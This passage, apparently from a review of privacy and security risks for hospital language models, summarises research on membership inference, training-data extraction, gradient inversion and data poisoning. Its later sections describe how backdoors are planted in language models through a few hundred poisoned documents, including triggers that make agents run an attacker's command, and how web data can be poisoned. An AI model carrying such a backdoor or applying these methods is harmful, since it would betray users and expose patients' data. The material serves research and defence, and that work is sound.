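- The answer must be able to reveal a secret. For this they require that the training data cover a whole population, that people who look alike to the attacker not differ in the secret, and that the attacker's prior knowledge be plausible.
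- The model must not be badly overfitted, meaning that its accuracy on training data may exceed its accuracy on new data by at most 10 percentage points.
- The model must be good enough for someone to deploy, with an accuracy within 5% of the best available.
- The attack must be reliable. Its false positive rate must be close to zero, and at least 95% of the records it flags must be members when 10% of the candidates are.
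- The attack must be affordable, which rules out those that cost as much as training the target model.

They applied these conditions to 13 well-known attacks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 of the combinations were reliable. Of the 37 for which they could measure overfitting, just 7 involved a model that was both competitive and not overfitted. No attack satisfied the last four conditions together. They conclude that the threat is weak and that defences that reduce accuracy are mostly not worth using.

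For reliability they use a formula from earlier work. If p is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flagged candidates who really are members is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If an attacker tests 100,000 people and 10% of them are members, the attack flags 200 of the 10,000 members and 90 of the 90,000 non-members, a precision of about 69%. If only 1% are members, it flags 20 members and 99 non-members, and the precision drops to 17%. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the same attack would have a precision of 95%.

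These rates are realistic for an image classifier. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that LiRA identified 2.5% of members of a standard image classifier's training data at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA's accuracy was 74% when they set its threshold using the true answers, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and 67% when the threshold had to come from the attacker's own reference models.

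The 95% standard is very hard to meet when members are rare. If 1% of candidates are members, the true positive rate must be at least 1,881 times the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even an attack that caught every member would have only 91% precision. The share of members depends on whom the attacker tests. It is very low among all adults in a city, but much higher among neighbours the attacker already knows attended the right clinic in the right year.

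### People whom the averages hide

One reply to Jebreel and colleagues is that a few people can be highly exposed even when most are safe. In their own tables for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, LiRA identified 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.001%. By the precision formula, about 96% of flagged images would be members even if only 1% of the candidates were. They accept that this attack is reliable, but it fails their test because the model was 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the best available and because LiRA needs 32 to 256 extra models. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would carry out this attack, but they don't show that a more accurate model would have no exposed minority.

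Unusual records are probably the most exposed. In experiments on image classifiers by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, mislabelling 10% of the training images raised the best attack's accuracy from 82% to 87%. This fits Feldman's theory that a model has to memorise examples it can't predict from the rest. In hospital data, such examples might include the records of patients with rare conditions or wrongly entered diagnoses.

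It may be hard to warn these people in advance. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA's result for many texts could flip if the model were trained on the same data in a different order. This gives an attacker another reason to doubt the result, but it doesn't protect a patient whom the attack correctly identifies as part of the training data for the hospital's released model.

### Models fine-tuned on small datasets

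The review by Jebreel and colleagues covers classifiers and leaves language models for later work. A hospital is quite likely to build its assistant by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, often in several passes. Experiments published in 2026 show that fine-tuning can leak far more about who was in the training data than one pass through a huge collection.

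Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, developed an attack that doesn't require the attacker to train reference models. It compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it was made from, looking only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Training on a text changes little where the model already predicts the right token, but where the model is wrong, it raises the right token's probability, often without making that token the model's first choice. The attack divides the sum of the increases in log probability at these positions by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data. The attacker runs each model only once per text, so the attack easily meets the condition of affordability.

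Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 passages of news text. When they adjusted all of its weights, the attack identified 98.1% of the training passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they used LoRA, which uses less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, the attack identified 4.3%. For GPT-2, a much smaller model, LoRA reduced the rate from 33.1% to 0.1%, no better than guessing. They tested a single LoRA setting, so other settings may leak more. They also kept the version of each model that did best on separate validation text, so they probably did not train the models for too long.

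Two other groups attacked fine-tuned models in similar ways. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared the two models' losses over many short stretches of a text and counted each comparison as a vote. Averaged over eleven datasets, their attack caught 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best earlier attack caught 5.2%. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, tested an attack that concentrates on the tokens hardest for the model to predict. Against a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, it caught 42.5% of members in a public collection of real clinical notes and 8.2% in a public synthetic collection.

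The table applies the precision formula to these results.

| Experiment | Members caught | False positive rate | Precision if 10% of candidates are members | Precision if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and colleagues, news, all weights trained | 98.1% | 0.1% | 99% | 91% |
| Ilić and colleagues, news, LoRA | 4.3% | 0.1% | 83% | 30% |
| Jawad and colleagues, clinical notes | 42.5% | 1% | 83% | 30% |
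| Jawad and colleagues, synthetic clinical notes | 8.2% | 1% | 48% | 8% |
| Chen, Du and colleagues, average of eleven datasets | 14.6% | 1% | 62% | 13% |

Only the first attack meets the 95% standard, and only when members are fairly common. But it does so with few resources and against an ordinary training method, so the conclusion that membership inference is a weak threat doesn't apply to fine-tuned language models in general.

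Fine-tuned language models leak more than the original ones, mainly because they are trained with several passes through a small dataset. A hospital that adapts a ready-made model to 10,000 notes therefore faces a greater privacy risk than one that trains a model on a single pass through billions of words. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found less leakage from fine-tuning in image classifiers. They trained one model from scratch and fine-tuned another on the same images, and one attack's accuracy was 82% on the first and 58% on the second. This doesn't contradict the language-model result, because their comparison kept the data fixed and changed the starting point.

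All three attacks on fine-tuned models need the probability that the model gives to each token of the record. Anyone with the weights can compute these probabilities, and some commercial and open-source serving software returns them, but a clinician who sees only the assistant's written replies can't use the attacks in this form. The attacker also needs a suitable original model for comparison. Jawad and colleagues found that their attack became nearly useless if the two models divided text into tokens differently. Adding noise in training also protected against the attack in their experiments, reducing the AUC for one model from 0.88 to 0.50 even at ε = 100, which gives almost no formal privacy guarantee.

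### When membership is the secret

The first condition of Jebreel and colleagues leads to what they call a paradox. A person can plausibly deny being the one whose record matches if the training data doesn't cover a whole population, but if it does, membership is already known. This argument is reasonable when an attacker uses membership to infer another fact, such as a patient's diagnosis.

It works less well when membership is itself the sensitive fact, as in a study of a rare disease. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge such cases and give addiction treatment programmes as an example. In these cases the data needn't cover a population, and the attacker only needs a reliable answer about one person.

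The attacker must already have the record, though, which limits the harm considerably. Someone who holds a clinic's note about a patient's HIV treatment learns little by confirming that a model was trained on it. The attacker gains most from a harmless-looking record in a sensitive dataset. For example, someone with a relative's genetic profile from an ancestry service might learn that the relative took part in a study of an inherited disease.

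Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision because a less precise attack leaves people room to deny the result. They concede that weaker evidence may still provide leads. In the example with 69% precision, someone who initially sees a 10% chance that an employee was in an addiction programme ends up thinking it more likely than not. The employee could truthfully point out that nearly a third of such results are wrong, but a suspicious employer might not be persuaded.

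## Experiments on recovering training data from open models

An attacker must already have a record to use membership inference on it. Extraction is potentially more harmful because it can reveal text the attacker has never seen. But language models also generate plausible but fake names, phone numbers and diagnoses, so an apparent leak is weak evidence until somebody checks it against the training data. Checking is easiest with open models, because anyone can download their weights and their training data is often at least partly known.

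Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated many passages and selected 1,800 to which GPT-2 gave unusually high probabilities compared with measures such as a smaller model's probabilities. OpenAI then searched the training data and confirmed that it contained 604 of them. Most were public material such as news stories, error logs and software licences, but 46 named people who weren't in the news and 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals.

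All of this text came from public web pages, so leaking it was much less serious than leaking hospital records would be. It could still do harm, since someone who posts a phone number for users of a software project may not want a chatbot to give it to strangers. GPT-2 also combined unrelated memorised fragments. One output described the real murder of a woman in 2013 and attributed it to a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting.

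### The 50-token test

That attack found examples of memorised text but couldn't show how much the model had memorised overall. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured this with a test that has since become standard. The tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The model always outputs the most probable next token, so the result is the same every time. In the paper's data, 50 tokens was about 25 words.

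The tester needs the training text to run the test, so the test measures what the model has stored better than what an outsider could get. It also suits models that simply continue a text, and commercial chatbots are harder to test this way. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that earlier work on long passages focused on open models, where researchers can control how the model picks each token.

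Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public dataset used to train them. They over-sampled repeated text to measure the effect of repetition. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, but the rate of reproduction rose steadily with the number of copies. A tenfold increase in model size raised the rate by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it, and the largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

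Some of these passages were easy to predict. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed about 6% of the sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. After allowing for this, Carlini and colleagues estimated from a random sample that the largest GPT-Neo model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

The GPT-2 experiments give an idea of how often text must be repeated before a model memorises it. One web page in the training data listed the same links repeatedly. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every tested link that appeared at least 33 times and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. Training went through the data about 12 times, so 33 appearances meant roughly 400 exposures. Feldman's argument concerns a very different kind of memorisation, in which a model learns the right label for an example that occurs once.

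Removing duplicates from the training data helps only partly. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, a model reproduced 3.6% when trained with the duplicates and 1.2% when trained without them. Removing duplicates made no difference for passages with far more copies, probably because the software missed near-duplicates. Notes that clinicians copy from one visit to the next could easily cause the same problem.

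Size is also a poor guide to memorisation across model families. OPT models, which were trained on a similar but deduplicated dataset, memorised much less of the Pile than GPT-Neo models did. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less than the smallest GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or the slightly different data.

### Near-copies and false alarms

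The 50-token test misses passages that the model would produce only some of the time. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. In one test on *The Great Gatsby*, the most probable continuation from a Llama model differed slightly from the book, so the model failed. But if it had chosen tokens partly at random, it would have produced the exact passage about once in seven attempts.

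Researchers can calculate this chance without generating anything, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. The model therefore predicts any passage with a p above 0.1% unusually well.

The test also rejects copies with trivial differences, such as an extra space after a dash. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured both omissions in OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They counted an output as a near-copy if at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements would turn it into the original. The table gives the share of Wikipedia passages that the 32-billion-parameter version reproduced.

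| What counts as a success | Exact copies only | Near-copies included |
|---|---|---|
| The model's single most probable continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The model has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a match | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found only about a quarter of the passages found by the broadest measure, and even the broadest measure's rate of 2.57% is a lower bound. Rates were close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model was trained.

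Tests with shorter passages can instead overcount memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 50 tokens and asked for the next 10. It completed 7.54% of passages from its training data, but it also completed 1.84% of passages from newer articles, which they used to estimate the false-alarm rate. Roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks could therefore be ordinary prediction. When they asked for 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

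Another experiment retested an attack that searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The attack's success doesn't by itself show that the model memorised the sentence, because it worked both on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

A model may also have memorised a passage that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by Dan Brown to estimate how well Llama 3.1 70B predicts unseen prose like that of *The Da Vinci Code*. Measured against that baseline, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Passages that only just counted as memorised would take almost seven times the age of the universe to extract at a thousand attempts a second. An attacker limited to 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably get exact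 copies of only 12.3% of the novel.

### Some whole books, and almost nothing of others

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. In each book, they tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character.

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. But 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book was in passages the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, and 43% was in passages it would reproduce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%. Most of the 200 books had figures closer to those for *Sandman Slim*.

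Memorisation varied by model as well as by book. At a threshold of one in 1,000 attempts, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. The most heavily memorised books were often popular ones, which websites may quote at length, but the researchers say nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others.

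In the most extreme case, researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and then repeatedly fed its own output back to it. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers also supplied chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, but they gave it no more of the story.

Two checks make it unlikely that these results were chance matches. Llama models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations from books published after their training. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

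This matters a great deal for copyright but less for privacy, since anyone can buy *Harry Potter*. A patient's discharge note is private and unlikely to appear in many places online. The book experiments prove that a model can store very long texts almost perfectly, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens to text that occurs only once in the training data.

### Matches in meaning

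After a model's initial training, developers usually train it further on selected questions and answers, much as a hospital might adapt a model to its own work. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover this later data from OLMo 2. They prompted the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, which appears mainly in the later training data, and the model generated its own questions and answers.

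They then compared the outputs with 939,000 real training examples. Comparing the wording found almost no matches. They also used an embedding model, which converts a text to a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By their conservative estimate, this found at least ten times as many matches. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its answer but changed the incorrect options. The wording score was 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the meaning score was 0.99.

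A smaller model trained on about 930,000 of the generated examples performed about as well on most tests as one trained on the original data, although it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with 66% for the other model. A competitor could therefore copy much of the value of a company's training data without recovering its exact words. In another experiment, a different model repeated questions from its reinforcement learning, even though this form of training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach the model to reproduce the questions.

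However, a match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a match in wording. A model that has learned to write school arithmetic problems will sometimes write one very like an existing problem, especially if there are 939,000 examples to compare it with. When Barbero and colleagues left out the user marker, outputs still had an average similarity of 0.86 to their closest training examples, compared with 0.89 with it. Comparing the outputs with similar questions that the model had never seen would help separate memorisation from imitation.

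Testing whether a model leaks patient records would require matching both meaning and exact details. A paraphrase that reveals someone's HIV status is a serious leak even if it shares few words with the original note. But a summary that gets the meaning right and attaches it to the wrong patient does not leak that patient's data.

### Filling in names and numbers

Diffusion language models are particularly relevant to redacted documents because they start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides, whereas most language models write from left to right. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They considered an attacker who obtains a copy of the emails with the personal details removed, perhaps through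 a court-ordered release, and uses the model to restore them.

| Model | Email addresses recovered before and after fine-tuning | Phone numbers recovered before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 1.4% → 40.5% | 0.3% → 28.9% |
| Dream-7B | 2.1% → 10.8% | 0.1% → 35.8% |

The low figures before fine-tuning show that the models could rarely guess these details from context. But the attack depends heavily on having the redacted copy. LLaDA recovered about 2% of the email addresses in the rest of a 100-token passage when given only the first 50 tokens, and about 6% when given 25 tokens from each end.

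Diffusion language models don't necessarily leak more training data than autoregressive ones. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same emails, and the model recovered 36% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. This rose to about 50% when they used the text after the address to choose among 16 generated guesses.

The experiments fine-tuned every model for five passes to make memorisation measurable, so these rates would probably be lower after a single pass, although fine-tuning often takes several. After further training on general instructions, LLaDA recovered fewer email addresses but still recovered about as many phone numbers. A hospital that trains a model on its original notes and shares a de-identified version with researchers could create the conditions this attack needs.

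### What clinical models reveal about patients

Earlier attempts, including some on clinical data, did not reliably recover personal details from BERT, an older model that also fills in blanks. Newer generative models do reproduce patient information. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The models became better at diagnosis but also regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details covered by US privacy law. The researchers reviewed 200 outputs by hand and found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive information, such as diagnoses and family relationships.

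These items can include dates as well as names, and one record can contain several, so the models didn't necessarily expose 3,192 people. Li and colleagues also found that models reproduced more when given longer inputs, which helps an attacker who already has part of the record. The counts don't show how often an outsider who knew only a patient's name could learn her diagnosis.

The researchers also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on MIMIC-III, a research collection of de-identified hospital records. Given 50 tokens from the collection, Me-LLaMA reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens 15.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2, a smaller general model. The gap probably overstates how much Me-LLaMA memorised about individual patients, because a model trained on hospital notes also learns their stock phrases and would predict those better even in notes it had never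 seen.

Stock phrases can dominate such results. When Li and colleagues examined 400 passages that another medical model had reproduced from clinical guidelines, 192 were the same kind of website disclaimer. Other passages contained drug instructions and patient-care guidance, which developers want a medical model to remember. It is difficult for a hospital to remove patient data while keeping this knowledge. Fine-tuning on new tasks may not help much, because up to 87% of the content that models had memorised from medical text survived it.

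### Reconstructing records from shared updates

In federated learning, hospitals jointly train a model by sending a central server their weight updates instead of patient records, but these updates can still reveal the records.

A very simple model shows why. It predicts a patient's risk by multiplying each of her measurements by a weight, then adding the results and a constant. If its prediction for a 70-year-old is too high by 0.2, the correction to the constant is proportional to 0.2, and the correction to the weight for age is proportional to 0.2 × 70 = 14. Anyone who sees both corrections can divide the second by the first to recover her age, and can recover every other measurement in the same way from the correction to its weight.

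Combining patients partly hides them. If the hospital adds a 40-year-old for whom the error is 0.3, the two corrections become 0.5 and 26. Dividing 26 by 0.5 gives 52, which is neither patient's age.

Larger models usually don't allow such a direct calculation, so attackers work by trial and error. In gradient inversion, the attacker starts with a guess, such as an image of random noise, and calculates the update it would have produced. The attacker then adjusts the guess to bring this update closer to the real one, and repeats the process thousands of times. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input x that minimises

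distance(g(x), g*)

where g(x) is the update that x would produce and g* is the one the hospital sent.

The first demonstrations recovered images from small, simple networks. Later ones recovered higher-resolution images from larger networks, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes extensions to large batches, updates collected over many rounds, and language models. Many of these experiments made the attack easier than it would normally be. For example, *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, tested it on batches of one image, the hardest conditions for the defence. Its experiments with five existing attacks suggested that the threat is mostly confined to the first few passes of training. A clinic that contributes only one or two records at that stage could still be exposed.

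Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether the attacks work on modern image models under realistic training. They first strengthened the standard attack so that a failure would be more informative. It failed to recover training images from any of three object-detection systems under normal training. One system became vulnerable only when participants trained it in a mode normally used for running a finished model. Image classifiers were harder to attack the closer their designs were to those that companies deploy. The researchers conclude that reconstruction is improbable in modern, well-optimised systems, even if each update comes from a single image.

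Valadi and colleagues are fairly clear about the limits of this conclusion, though several of them work for Scaleout Systems, a company that sells federated learning software. The conclusion assumes that the server follows the rules and doesn't tamper with the model to make it leak. It also excludes attackers who have a second model that captures what the private images tend to look like, and such attackers have recovered recognisable images from modern networks. The experiments used only images, so the results may not apply to clinical notes or tables of test results.

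Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might allow one participant to reconstruct another's private information, and the project was not extended. Its models used tables of patient data, so the early successes with images and the later failures could not be used to estimate the project's risk.

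## Experiments that corrupt training data

The attackers in the membership inference and extraction experiments did not change the training data. An attacker who can add to that data may be able to make the trained model perform worse, plant a backdoor in it, or make it reveal more about other people's records.

### Lower quality and hidden triggers

Some poisoning lowers the quality of everything a model does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this by training matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text. They then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts:

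perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the correct tokens)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as guessing at random among 20 options.

The relative rise in perplexity was roughly C × s^a, where s is the corrupted share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues prove that if the model responds smoothly to corrupted data, the exponent a should normally be 2, so cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The values they measured were not whole numbers. Like Feldman's theory, their explanation starts from the importance of rare examples. Training that lets a model learn from rare examples also lets it learn from corrupted ones. In their simplified model, this lowers a below 2, so small amounts of corrupted data do more harm than the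 smooth case predicts.

Developers routinely check how well a model predicts ordinary text, so they have a fair chance of noticing this kind of damage. But they don't have a copy of the model trained on clean data to compare it with, and might blame a small decline on something else. The attacker also needs a lot of poisoned data. Halder and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the training data than backdoor studies do, which fits Kearns and Li's bound on how much corruption a learner can withstand.

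A backdoor is harder to notice because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and compared its scores on eight standard benchmarks with those of the original model. No score differed by more than one percentage point.

A security team that judges a model only by its overall score can miss the effects of poisoned training data. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two small language models to classify security alerts as malicious or harmless. They trained the models on 1,000 correctly labelled alerts and 100 malicious alerts from a single user, which they labelled as harmless. Both models scored 82.7%, up from about 18% before fine-tuning, but classified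 every malicious alert from that user as harmless.

But 85% of the correctly labelled alerts were harmless, so a model that called everything harmless would score about as well. One of the untuned models scored 17.3%, and 17.3 and 82.7 add up to exactly 100. These scores would result if the untuned model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert harmless. If so, the poisoning broke the detectors completely, and a test on malicious alerts from other users would have shown this.

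### 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoning the initial training of language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safe because the attacker would need so many documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the percentage of poisoned documents matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, making 72 models in total.

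The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish consists of improbable tokens, so its perplexity is very high. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably garbled.

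The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest models were still vulnerable despite having seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, presumably because none of that text contradicted the planted association.

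They tried only three quantities of documents, so the number needed to implant the backdoor could still grow somewhat with model size. For example, a rise from 110 to 240 documents would have produced the same successes and failures. But a steep increase is unlikely, because the backdoor took hold at similar stages of training in models of different sizes.

The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%. In another, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The language-switching backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had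 1,000 examples or 100,000. This is perhaps the more worrying result for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes, since one careless or malicious contractor could supply 90 examples.

Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The German-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and how quickly it faded depended on how the poison had been spread through the data. Training against the bad behaviour worked much faster. Training on 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly removed it from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Writing these examples required knowing what the backdoor did, which a hospital that doesn't suspect a backdoor wouldn't know.

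The main result also has limits. An assistant that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but users can see that something is wrong, which they can't when it gives a plausible false diagnosis. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and none of the 72 models went through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get them there.

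### Backdoors that survive further training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor on models that did go through the later stages of training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would run the attacker's program.

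They compared two types of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that already occurs on the target's computers, so the attacker needs no access to them. The table gives the share of test requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
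|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

If the 32 attempts are independent, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt is enough to produce the 92.7%. That rate would still be high enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day.

Ordinary tests again did not reveal the poisoning. Before the later stages, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

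The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to this attack, in which 0.1% of the data amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. They had the resources for only one such run. Teaching a model a harmful action that survives further training therefore seems to take far more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish, though larger models may require fewer than these small ones.

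*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of poison, which consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. When these made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. Less of the effect remained in larger models after this training, about 40% in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

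One possible reason for the opposite trends is that instruction training includes many ordinary questions and advice, which may overwrite a planted opinion, but never includes the trigger. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and both used models too small to establish what happens in leading models.

Hu and colleagues consider checking what an agent does more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, and its owner can restrict what it may run or require a person to approve risky actions. These controls help much less with an assistant that only writes text, because a false sentence in a summary doesn't have to pass through them.

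### Whether outsiders can reach the data

Hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could do this. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from them. If a domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images.

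They bought a few such domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. On their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in a copy of one dataset, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. They described a similar weakness in Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots can preserve vandalism that editors remove minutes later.

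Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains in this way, and found none. They warned the maintainers, who then added integrity checks to six of the ten datasets examined. These checks let a user reject any file that differs from the original, but they also reject pictures that a website has merely resized. Three datasets released after the warning did not include integrity checks.

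Language models train mostly on text from the wider web, and here the attacker's main obstacle is the developer's filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page ends up in a training set. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Simulated comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those then survived filtering for language and quality:

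0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do this, but they posted nothing on real websites, and spam protection could lower the success rate considerably. They also tested only one filtering process, which was openly published, while the leading companies have their own.

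Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison designed to produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The gibberish attack that needed only 250 documents may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove. Developers could also strip comments from pages, or give less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously.

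These methods can corrupt the general model that a hospital buys or downloads before adding its own data, but not the hospital's own records, which an outsider can't edit by commenting on a website.

### False medical information

False medical information planted in training data can do harm without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack in a *Nature Medicine* study by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health agency AHRQ. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

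In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, models fine-tuned on poisoned samples gave more harmful advice but kept their scores on MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, three common tests of medical knowledge.

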